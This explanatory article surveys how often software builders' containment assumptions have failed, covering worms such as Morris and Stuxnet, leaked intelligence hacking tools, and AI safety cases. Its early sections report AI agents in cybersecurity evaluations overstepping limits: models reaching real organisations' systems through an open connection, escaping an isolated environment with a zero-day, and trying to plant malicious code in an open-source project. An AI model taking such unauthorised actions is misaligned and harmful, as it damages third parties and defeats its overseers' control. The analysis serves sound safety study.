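# How often software builders' containment assumptions have failed in practice

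## What a containment assumption is and what counts as its failure

Software can escape its builders' control in two ways. A program can spread to machines its builder never meant it to reach, as the computer worm Stuxnet did when it travelled far beyond its target, an Iranian nuclear plant. Or someone can give a copy to people the owner never approved, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to selected researchers.

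Both events contradicted a containment assumption, which is a builder's stated or implied belief that a piece of software will stay within a given boundary. Intelligence agencies hold such beliefs about their hacking tools. AI developers hold them about the models they test and sell, and also base safety arguments on them. Any estimate of how often these beliefs are false depends heavily on what counts as a boundary, as crossing it, and as an opportunity to cross it.

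### Reach, possession and use

The boundary of reach is the limit on which machines a running program can spread to or act on. For example, an office backup program should copy files only from the office's own computers. This limit fails if the program copies files from the laptop of a visitor who has joined the wireless network.

The boundary of possession is the limit on who holds a working copy. A film studio relies on this boundary when it sends an unreleased film to a few reviewers, and the boundary fails when a reviewer's copy appears on a file-sharing site.

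The boundary of use is the limit on what people do with software they hold or can access. Suppose a company sells an app for finding lost phones, and a customer uses it to secretly track a former partner. The customer bought the app honestly and it works as designed, so the boundary of possession has held and only the boundary of use has failed.

The other combinations also occur. An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) can break into a stranger's server while the model file stays on its developer's machines. A stolen copy of the model can sit unused on a thief's disk. A boundary can also be inadequate without a technical breach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that operators grant broad access because it is convenient, and that people can act on what a text-only system tells them.

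So a promise about one boundary is little assurance about the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to controls that would make it "extremely difficult" for non-state actors, and eventually for states, to steal its models. That commitment covers only possession of the models, and it takes effect only once the developer sees evidence of certain dangerous capabilities. The evaluation gave it no credit for measurable containment thresholds because it contained no numbers. Without them, nobody can say how often theft would have to occur to show that it was not "extremely difficult".

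### Exploits, weights and sandboxes

A few technical terms recur in almost every case. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, typically to get into a system or run commands on it. A zero-day is a flaw for which the software's maker has issued no fix, usually because the maker does not know of it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study of more than 200 such exploits for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Zero-days are valuable because installing every update does not protect against them. The payload is the part of a malicious program that does its intended work, not the part that spreads it. A worm can carry its payload to thousands of machines and set it off on only a few, so its builder may correctly predict which machines it will damage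 but be wrong about where it will spread.

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks, and the developer can't switch it off. Customers who use the same model through a website are still subject to these controls.

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running software that one does not trust. One of several definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an environment that keeps potentially malicious software from every resource except those it is authorised to use. That describes a sandbox that works, but real ones have flaws like any other software, and people buy and sell ways to exploit them. Seven of the 207 exploits that Ablon and Bogart catalogued were for escaping a sandbox or a hypervisor (the layer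 that keeps virtual machines on one computer apart), and buyers pay more for an exploit that can do this. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that containment for a capable AI agent is more a rule that the whole system has to enforce continuously than a sealed place. Inspecting the system once is therefore not enough, because a changed setting or a new connection can break the rule at any moment.

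### Escape, leak and deliberate release

An escape occurs when a running program acts on or spreads to systems outside its boundary of reach. A leak occurs when someone outside the boundary of possession gets a copy against the owner's wishes. A deliberate release occurs when the builder or owner chooses to give up the boundary, for instance by publishing the code.

A leak and a deliberate release may make software equally public and cause the same harm, but only the leak is evidence that the builder was wrong about who would have it. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has made no mistake about who will hold them, although it may still be wrong about what they will do. Difficult cases depend on what the owner wanted, so an employee who posts the company's code without permission has leaked it, even though the copy came from inside. An AI agent that copied its own weights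 to an outside server would produce both an escape and a leak.

### Which events count

An event counts as a failure of a containment assumption if it passes three tests:

1. The builder stated a boundary or plainly relied on one.
2. The software crossed it.
3. The crossing is documented, whether by the builder, an affected party or an independent investigator.

The third test keeps out rumour, at the price of a count that will always run low.

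In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed an incident that clearly counts as a containment failure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt told each model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the exercises. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. This counts as a failure because the boundary was stated in writing, the models actually crossed it, and the builder reported the crossing. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem; the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Claude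 did not copy itself out, so the boundary of possession held.

Claude's case counts as a failed containment assumption even though Claude did not break out, because Anthropic and its partner thought the environment was sealed and it was not. Anthropic contrasted the case with that of OpenAI's models, which used a zero-day to get out of an isolated environment, while Claude went through an open path. That difference matters a lot for judging what a model is capable of, but hardly at all for judging builders' beliefs. If anything, open paths deserve more attention in a count of this kind, since software needs no special skill to use them.

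A case from the same month is much harder to classify. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the abilities of advanced models, covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI documented these actions, but it is unclear whether the case meets the first test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, had not told the agents to keep off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and maintains that no agent escaped the sandbox around its internal systems.

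On the other hand, AISI writes that it granted access so that agents could download tools, and that it did not anticipate their using it against real people. It adds that explicit instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend). That looks like an implied belief about where the agents would act, but whether AISI "plainly relied" on it is a matter of judgement. It is more cautious to leave the case out of a strict count of escapes, list it separately, and give totals with and without it.

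### Where a boundary sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A deployment-boundary assumption is a premise in that argument that concerns where a model runs, who holds or uses it, and what it can reach.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full argument for a hypothetical developer, and it is easy to find the boundaries in it. The top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it, labelled C1 to C3:

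- C1: the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- C2: if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, that help keeps the risk below the threshold.
- C3: the safeguards will stay in place.

Nearly all the evidence supports C2. Paid testers try to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model turns the time they need into an estimate of expected harm. C3 rests on the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That judgement depends on a boundary around who holds the weights, because anyone who held them could run the model without safeguards. If that boundary failed, the top claim would no longer follow, even if every measurement under C2 were correct. C1 also depends on a boundary, since it rules out an assistant that causes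 harm by acting on outside systems itself.

Clymer and colleagues state these premises explicitly, but elsewhere readers often have to infer them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a published argument about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The argument applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not establish whether that meant use by some research teams or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. A boundary that vague is hard to rely on, and it is nearly impossible to tell when it has failed.

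### Why a rate needs exposure

Measuring how often containment fails requires a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined group per unit of exposure. A list of failures, however long, is not enough to calculate one. Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure. It might be measured in years of storage for a stored hacking tool, copies for a restricted file, and evaluation runs for an AI agent, where each run is one attempt by a model at one test task.

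NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, for example, requires companies to report certain self-driving car crashes to the US road safety regulator, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The regulator therefore warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for exposure, and that a company with more reported crashes may have more cars driving many more miles.

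Exposure figures exist for the two disclosures of July 2026. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure is 10 in 122, or about one in 12. AISI ran a single hard challenge with the internet open by design, whereas Anthropic's review covered runs from many exercises in which a model could have obtained access, so the figures don't show that agents at AISI were 2,000 times as prone to misbehave. The number of failures also depends on the unit counted. AISI's one incident comprised 10 runs and 19 separate actions, so a headline could report one, 10 or 19 failures.

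### What each kind of evidence can give

Case reports are the best source on how boundaries fail, because they describe what the builders believed, how the boundary was crossed and how the crossing was discovered in more detail than any statistic. They are a poor source on how often boundaries fail, as other fields established long ago. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes voluntary incident reports from pilots and controllers as very effective for identifying hazards but generally unsuitable for working out distributions or trends, since an unknown share of similar events goes unreported. In medicine, a case series includes only patients who have already had the outcome of interest and omits those who stayed well. *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies in systematic reviews* notes that absolute risk cannot be calculated from such a series.

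Public databases of AI incidents have this weakness and others. They depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own sample. They can also count one event several times. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that the OECD's incident monitor splits single incidents into several entries because it processes news in four-day windows, while articles about an incident may keep appearing for months or years.

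Data on whole groups can give rates because they include the members to which nothing happened. In their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart had records of exploits that outsiders had found and of others that remained unknown to the public, so they could estimate that about 5.7 percent of a given stock of zero-days become known through outside discovery within a year. This rate measures independent discovery, not leaks, and it may not apply beyond the exploits studied. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* cautions that a study may meet the formal definition of a cohort and still describe only a highly selected set of cases, and the RAND exploits came through a particular group of researchers.

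Audits count failures in logged activity. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the private audit data of organisations that run AI systems as the most direct source of exposure figures. But audits can miss failures. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used an automated first pass to flag 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. The wider search makes a large undetected incident less likely, but it does not provide a better denominator for a failure rate, because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to attacking computer systems.

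Controlled tests measure behaviour under set conditions, so their results allow a fair comparison between models but do not show how often models escape in ordinary work. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation and found that the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of trials, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is wary of generalising from these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

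Computer modelling is even further from observation. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulated agents under different levels of control and got an incident rate of about 2.5 percent where controls were weak. There was no real-world rate for this kind of event to check the result against.

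## Programs that spread further than their builders intended

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without attaching to other software. Where good records exist, the limits builders set on where a worm spreads have failed much more often than the limits they set on what its payload does.

### The Xerox PARC worms

In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the first programs called "worms", which were meant to be useful. PARC had more than 100 computers on a local network, and many sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software that ran shared jobs, such as animation and network tests, on the idle machines. Each copy, or segment, ran on one machine and stayed in contact with the others. If a segment disappeared, the rest found another idle machine and copied the program onto it.

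To limit the worm's spread, every segment in the simplest design carried the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. To protect colleagues, a worm could enter only an idle machine that accepted a request to restart. The programs also contained no code for writing to a local disk, so they could not damage a disk that someone had left in the drive.

One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and the next morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed on arrival. They thought the worm kept looking for more machines because it never reached the number of segments that was supposed to cap its size.

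Some of the machines that might have been running the worm were behind locked doors. The researchers had an "ill-formed but very real" worry about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a special network message to stop every segment. It worked, although 100 crashed machines were left around the building. The limit on disks also held, and Shoch and Hupp knew of no case in which a worm had tried to write to one.

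Shoch and Hupp later found other ways for a worm to outgrow its limit. If a network fault split a two-machine worm, each half would register the other as failed and add a replacement machine, leaving two worms when the connection returned. They added more error checks and a separate monitoring program that could shrink a worm or shut it down. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month, though Shoch and Hupp admitted that they did not fully understand the unstable growth.

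The size limit worked only if every segment had accurate information about the network. The disk limit did not depend on that information, because the researchers had imposed it by leaving disk access out of the program.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research centres. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted the worm to spread widely, to show that network security was inadequate, while using so little computing time that nobody would notice it. He therefore set no limit on which sites it could enter, but intended it to keep only one copy on each machine.

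To avoid duplicates, Morris had the worm check each computer for an existing copy. But he feared that administrators would block the worm by faking a positive result, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He also expected routine shutdowns, typically every week or two, to clear away any copies that built up.

Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine, which made one in seven too high a rate for lasting copies. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, a technical report from Purdue University, records more than 225 infection attempts on a single computer at the University of Chicago in seven and a half hours. If all of those had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 lasting copies on it.

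Spafford, who worked from the worm's code, describes the rule a little differently from the court. In his account, one copy in seven never checked for others, and he thinks this was probably the main reason that machines became overloaded. He also found other weaknesses in the safeguard. A copy that detected another did a good deal of work before quitting, and the check could fail on a heavily loaded machine. The safeguard therefore became weaker as copies accumulated.

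Within hours, computers at major research centres had slowed drastically or crashed. Morris had no equivalent of PARC's emergency stop and had designed the worm to be hard to kill. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. The network and its machines were so overloaded that the message took more than 24 hours to get through.

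Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected, even though it is one of the best-studied failures on record. The usual figure is 6,000. Hoy, Brewer and colleagues (1989), in *Computer Security*, a US General Accounting Office report, found that someone had reportedly reached this figure by taking an estimate that 10 percent of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole Internet. But not all sites had as many vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

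The worm destroyed no files and intercepted no private mail because Morris had not written code to do either. Computer experts told Hoy and colleagues that a few changes would have let it erase files. Classified systems escaped infection because their owners had kept them physically separate from the Internet.

*Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that a Cornell commission accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to access the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to cause any loss, so his mistaken belief about how the worm would behave was no defence.

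### Where Stuxnet went

The Belarusian security company VirusBlokAda first reported Stuxnet in June 2010. Its most likely purpose was to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, by tampering with the industrial controllers that ran them. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it.

According to the officials who spoke to the newspaper, the worm "was never supposed to leave the Natanz machines". The legal case study *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints much of that account. The code also appears designed to limit the worm's spread. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the US security company Symantec, found that the worm spread only over local networks and on removable drives, and that a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its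 third infection. Such measures slow a worm down and keep it near its starting point, but they do not confine it to a particular organisation.

Stuxnet's spread is unusually easy to trace because each copy carried a log of the computers it had passed through. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 distinct samples and used their logs to reconstruct about 12,000 infections. All of them traced back to ten initial infections, between June 2009 and May 2010, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name the organisations. *Stuxnet* (2014), published by the Russian security company Kaspersky, named them with varying degrees of certainty, based on the company's own collection of more than 2,000 files.

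| Organisation (Kaspersky's identification) | Line of work | Initial infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Kala, probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development | May 2010 (three computers) |

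These ten infections had very different results. In the logs Kaspersky had, the worm never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed. At Behpajooh, the first and third infections hardly spread, but the second, in March 2010, started the worldwide epidemic. The March 2010 version accounts for 69 percent of the infections Symantec traced, and it has a single starting point in the logs, so roughly 8,300 infections go back to one computer.

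Kaspersky attributes this to the worm's move from Behpajooh, on 24 April 2010, into a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh has links to dozens of other enterprises. The worm infected thousands of systems within two or three months and had reached companies in Russia and Belarus by July. The April 2010 version was almost identical to the March one but spread much less, which suggests that where a copy landed mattered more than how its builders had written it. Symantec warns that this comparison may be distorted because it recovered only a small share of all copies. Still, the 2009 infections stayed local and would have been a poor guide to how the worm spread in 2010.

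The worldwide count of infected computers comes from a different source, Symantec's monitoring of traffic to the worm's control servers, which began in July 2010. By 29 September, Symantec had seen about 100,000 infected hosts, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and network addresses in more than 155 countries. The true total was higher because this method misses machines that could not connect to those servers. The 12,000 traced infections are a sample equal to about 12 percent of the hosts Symantec counted.

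### How Stuxnet got out

In the press account, Stuxnet escaped from Natanz. Officials told *The New York Times* that an error in a new version had let it spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later left the plant and went online, the worm could not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. One official told President Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code. David Sanger, who reported the story, told Michigan Public (2012) that he and his colleagues had at first assumed that intelligence officials had released Stuxnet on the internet in the hope of getting it into Iran's nuclear facilities.

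The infection logs point to a different route. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Liam O'Murchu, who co-wrote the Symantec dossier, concluded from the logs that every infection began outside the plant. On this account, the attackers infected companies with ties to the nuclear programme because the plant had no internet connection, and the worm then reached the rest of the world from one of those companies. The press account also fits badly with how the worm spread, since a program that travels over local networks and removable drives would not go around the world merely because someone connected a laptop to the internet.

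The logs are much better evidence of the worm's route than the officials' accounts. The worm wrote them as it spread, and two companies with separate collections traced it to the same kind of starting point. However, the logs would not show a line of infection that began inside Natanz and left no recovered copies. The officials' accounts are better evidence of what the builders believed, or at least of what they told the president. Even if the officials were wrong about how the worm got out, they could have been truthful about being surprised.

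If the press account is right, the builders meant to confine the worm to machines at the Natanz plant, and a coding error let it spread further. But if the logs are right, they cannot have expected it to stay at Natanz, because they started it elsewhere and needed it to travel. At most, they could have assumed that it would stay within the plant and a handful of contractors.

Symantec suggests that Stuxnet's builders may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach their target. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) similarly argue, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, that Stuxnet had to spread to have a good chance of getting onto a removable drive that someone would plug into the control system. The 2010 versions had more ways of spreading than the version from June 2009, which supports this reading, since the builders evidently loosened their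 own limits. Kaspersky, however, attributes the wider spread to "certain errors or design flaws" that caused the builders to lose control.

Stuxnet can reasonably be counted as an escape. It is hard to believe that its builders meant it to reach computers in 155 countries, and the officials' account, though anonymous, is direct evidence that they expected the worm to stay put. But the case is poor evidence that a programming error caused the spread, though people often cite it as such.

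### A payload with a narrow trigger

Stuxnet's destructive payload stayed within the limits its builders set. According to Albright and colleagues, it acted only if it found a specific Siemens processor connected to a particular communications module, together with enough frequency converters (devices that set motor speed) from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. This combination was uncommon, although the processor itself was widely used. Tens of thousands of computers outside Iran carried the worm, but no plant elsewhere is known to have suffered the kind of damage it was built to cause.

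Stuxnet's effect inside Natanz is harder to establish. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the peak. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, since centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, at rates of up to 10 percent a year. The trigger may even have been too narrow. One of the plant's main groups of centrifuges showed no obvious damage, possibly because it used frequency converters from other suppliers.

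The limit on the payload was easier to keep than the limit on spread. The payload only had to check one thing about the machine it was on, and it did nothing if the check failed. A limit on spread has to hold on every machine the worm reaches, including machines its builder doesn't know about, and each failure creates more copies whose limits can also fail. Stuxnet's spread also depended on people who carried drives and laptops between companies, and its builders couldn't control them.

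After the worm escaped, its builders could no longer keep it secret. In August and September 2010, Microsoft fixed two of the flaws it used, and security companies published detailed analyses of its code. Every infected computer also held a working copy, so the builders no longer had sole possession of the weapon. Albright and colleagues warned at the time that hostile countries might attack US facilities with a modified version.

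Obama let the attacks continue. Officials told *The New York Times* that another version knocked out just under 1,000 centrifuges within a week of the meeting where he made that decision. That would put the damage in the summer of 2010, several months after the losses that Albright and colleagues found in international inspectors' reports. The officials may have been describing a second round of damage, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely on their account for details.

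### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a program called NotPetya began disabling computers in Ukraine, and within hours it was also disabling computers at companies in other countries. The attackers delivered it through an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many firms use to file Ukrainian taxes. It then spread inside company networks, partly by using EternalBlue, an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, but Russia denied responsibility.

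Neither NotPetya's builders nor anyone who spoke to them is known to have stated an intended limit on its spread. The closest evidence of one is that the program entered through M.E.Doc, which is used by companies that do business in Ukraine. But some of those companies were local offices of multinationals whose internal networks crossed borders. NotPetya badly disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and TNT Express, a European subsidiary of FedEx. US prosecutors, who charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, put the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. The most widely quoted estimate of the worldwide cost is $10 billion.

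The payload had no trigger like Stuxnet's, so it damaged files in any country it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid had no working way to recover their files.

Some evidence suggests that the builders assumed the harm would stay mostly in Ukraine. They chose Ukrainian software as their way in, and the program searched for other computers on networks connected to the ones it had entered, not across the whole internet. The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack that day, which Russian officers presumably did not want.

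There is stronger evidence that the attackers did not care how far NotPetya spread. The security company ESET found that their access to M.E.Doc let them collect the official registration number of each Ukrainian organisation that used it. They could have picked out individual targets, but they released a program that did not distinguish between them. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". NotPetya's builders neither stated a boundary nor plainly relied on one, so it fails the first test for a failed containment assumption, however far it spread. It belongs on a separate list, as does the AISI incident of 2026.

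### Gauss and the locked payload

Kaspersky discovered Gauss, a spying program, in 2012 and recorded more than 2,500 infections from late May of that year, most of them in the Middle East. One part, which travelled on USB sticks, contained an encrypted payload that its builders meant only for a particular system or systems.

Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that Gauss derives the key to its payload from the configuration of the computer it is on, including the presence of one specific piece of software. Because the key is not stored in the program, the payload can be unlocked and run only on the right machine. This is a stronger limit than Stuxnet's trigger conditions, which any analyst with a copy could read and a hostile programmer could remove. People who obtained Gauss had the encrypted payload but could not study or reuse it.

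Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of combinations without success and then appealed to the public for help. In December 2012 Jens Steube, who wrote a well-known password recovery tool, released free software for attacking the payload's encryption. *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), published by Kaspersky, still listed the payload among the year's unsolved mysteries. No solution appears to have been published in 14 years, even though professionals have had the file, but someone may have found one and kept it private.

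The lock protected only that one payload. Other parts of Gauss gathered information from the computers they infected, whether or not these matched the target, and there is no evidence that the builders confined its spread to the target. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the payload ever ran, or that it ran only on the target, since any other computer with the same configuration would have unlocked it too. Anyone who has kept a copy could open the payload just by correctly guessing the target's configuration.

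## Hacking tools that left their owners' hands

The builders of Gauss locked its payload so that a stranger with a copy could not use it. Most owners of hacking tools rely on the simpler assumption that no stranger will ever get a copy. Keeping copies from strangers matters more for exploits than for most software, because an exploit works for anyone who has it until the people it threatens install a fix. Intelligence agencies and their suppliers have lost control of their tools in several ways, and the way a tool got out has strongly affected how soon its owner noticed.

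### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. The Hill reported in December 2017 that the NSA had still not confirmed the flaws were its own. But former officials told *The Washington Post* that year that the agency had used one of the tools, a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, for more than five years. They said the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

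Some public evidence suggests such a warning. The Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January 2017, which gave the NSA advance notice of what the group could release. Microsoft fixed the EternalBlue flaw on 14 March without crediting anyone for finding it, although it named the finders of many other flaws in the same round of updates, as Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out. The group published EternalBlue a month later, on 14 April, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

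Microsoft reviewed twelve of the published exploits in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017). Earlier updates had dealt with nine, and the other three did not work on any product version it still supported, so a supported and fully updated computer was safe from all twelve on the day of the leak. Some of the fixes dated back to 2008, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits*.

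Many computers were not fully updated on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak, when a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, wrote that it had "cost billions", as reported in Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

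At a White House (2017) briefing, Bossert formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry and said the attack had put lives at risk in Britain's health service. He thought the attackers had not singled out the worst-hit places, which were those with the weakest defences. Paying the ransom did not unlock victims' computers. Bossert also admitted that the United States had been lucky, because a programmer found and used a kill switch in WannaCry. NotPetya's builders used the same exploit six weeks after the WannaCry attack.

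It is hard to say how much of this damage to attribute to the NSA's loss, because a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from Microsoft's fix and written a new exploit. The leak saved North Korea that work by supplying a working tool. It is much clearer that the loss was irreversible. The NSA could not recall the copies, and the only remedy was a fix that hundreds of thousands of strangers had to install, many of whom had not done so after 59 days.

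### The theft the CIA did not notice

The CIA learned from WikiLeaks in March 2017 that it had lost a large part of its hacking arsenal. WikiLeaks called the collection "Vault 7" and published mostly documents, withholding most of the working code. Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the agency's hacking unit, had copied the material in spring 2016. A jury convicted him in 2022.

The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reviewed the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report in 2020. The task force had only a rough idea of how much the thief had taken, estimating at least 180 gigabytes of data and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. It blamed a unit that had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. The unit's staff shared administrator passwords and did not keep the most sensitive weapons separate from the rest.

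Nobody monitored users on the network that held the tools, and its servers kept no good record of activity, so the theft went unnoticed for about a year. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had stolen the data and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They thought the same was true of most data on the agency's mission systems.

This is an unusually direct admission from an owner that it could not detect a failure of its own containment. It also means that the public record of stolen tools is biased toward thefts that someone chose to publicize. Both owners' losses became public because WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers wanted attention. A foreign intelligence service that steals a tool has good reason to keep quiet, so a count of known thefts will miss most cases of this kind.

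### Tools that targets captured

An agency can lose a hacking tool without anyone breaking into its network. Using the tool usually requires sending at least part of it to someone else's computer, whose owner may be recording what arrives. Two security companies have found evidence that Chinese hackers obtained NSA tools this way, or in a similar way, well before the Shadow Brokers published them.

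Symantec reported the first case in May 2019. A group it calls Buckeye, which researchers widely link to China, had used a version of an NSA program called DoublePulsar since at least March 2016, 13 months before the program leaked publicly. DoublePulsar is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one, and the group did not seem to have the rest of the NSA's tools. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely observed an NSA attack and rebuilt the program from the network traffic it recorded. It also considered theft from a poorly secured server and help from an insider, but saw less evidence for either.

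In the second case, the Israeli security company Check Point reported in February 2021 that APT31, another Chinese group, had made its own copy of an NSA exploit for Windows in 2014 and had used it since at least 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 after the American defence company Lockheed Martin reported an attack, so APT31 may well have used the copy against an American target. Check Point could not tell where the group had got the original. APT31 might have captured it during an NSA attack on a Chinese network, found it on a third party's network that both were spying on, or taken it from the NSA's own attack servers.

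Coincidence is a weak explanation for the close similarities these companies found in the code. Different people do find the same flaws independently, as Ablon and Bogart's RAND study showed, but they are unlikely to write such similar code to exploit them. The companies' account of how the tools changed hands is less well supported, since both inferred the route from the code rather than observing it.

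Symantec reported its discovery three years after Buckeye's first known use of the tool, and Check Point reported its own about seven years after APT31 made its copy. The companies could recognise the copies because the Shadow Brokers had by then published the originals. If the originals had stayed secret, researchers would probably have taken both programs for Chinese work.

Because a target can capture a tool used against it, a tool's exposure depends on how often an agency uses it as well as how long the agency stores it. Every operation puts the tool, or part of it, within reach of someone who might copy it, so there have been far more opportunities to copy a tool used against 500 targets than one used against five. Better storage doesn't reduce this risk, and an agency that avoids it by never using the tool has no reason to own the tool.

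These captures are harder to classify than the CIA's loss. Agencies know that a target may catch a tool, and can plan to stop using it if that happens. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether it realised that Chinese groups had its code. The flaw that APT31 exploited stayed unpatched for about two years after the group's first known attacks, which suggests that the NSA either did not know about the copy or thought the exploit was worth the risk. The NSA would have been wrong about who had its code only in the first case.

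### The insider who oversaw the leak inquiry

Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, builds exploits for governments. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

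Trenchant meant the components exclusively for "the U.S. government and select allies", according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Williams's lawyer told the court that they were commercial products, which the company could have sold to any customer without government permission. Both statements could be accurate, because a company can choose to sell to fewer customers than the law allows. Either way, Trenchant had not approved this buyer.

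Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. That is a strong barrier to outsiders, but Williams had top-level access and could see all the activity on the network. The company did not catch him. Zetter, in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, sets out the sequence from court records:

- In April 2022, Williams contacted Operation Zero and agreed a price of $240,000 for the first component.
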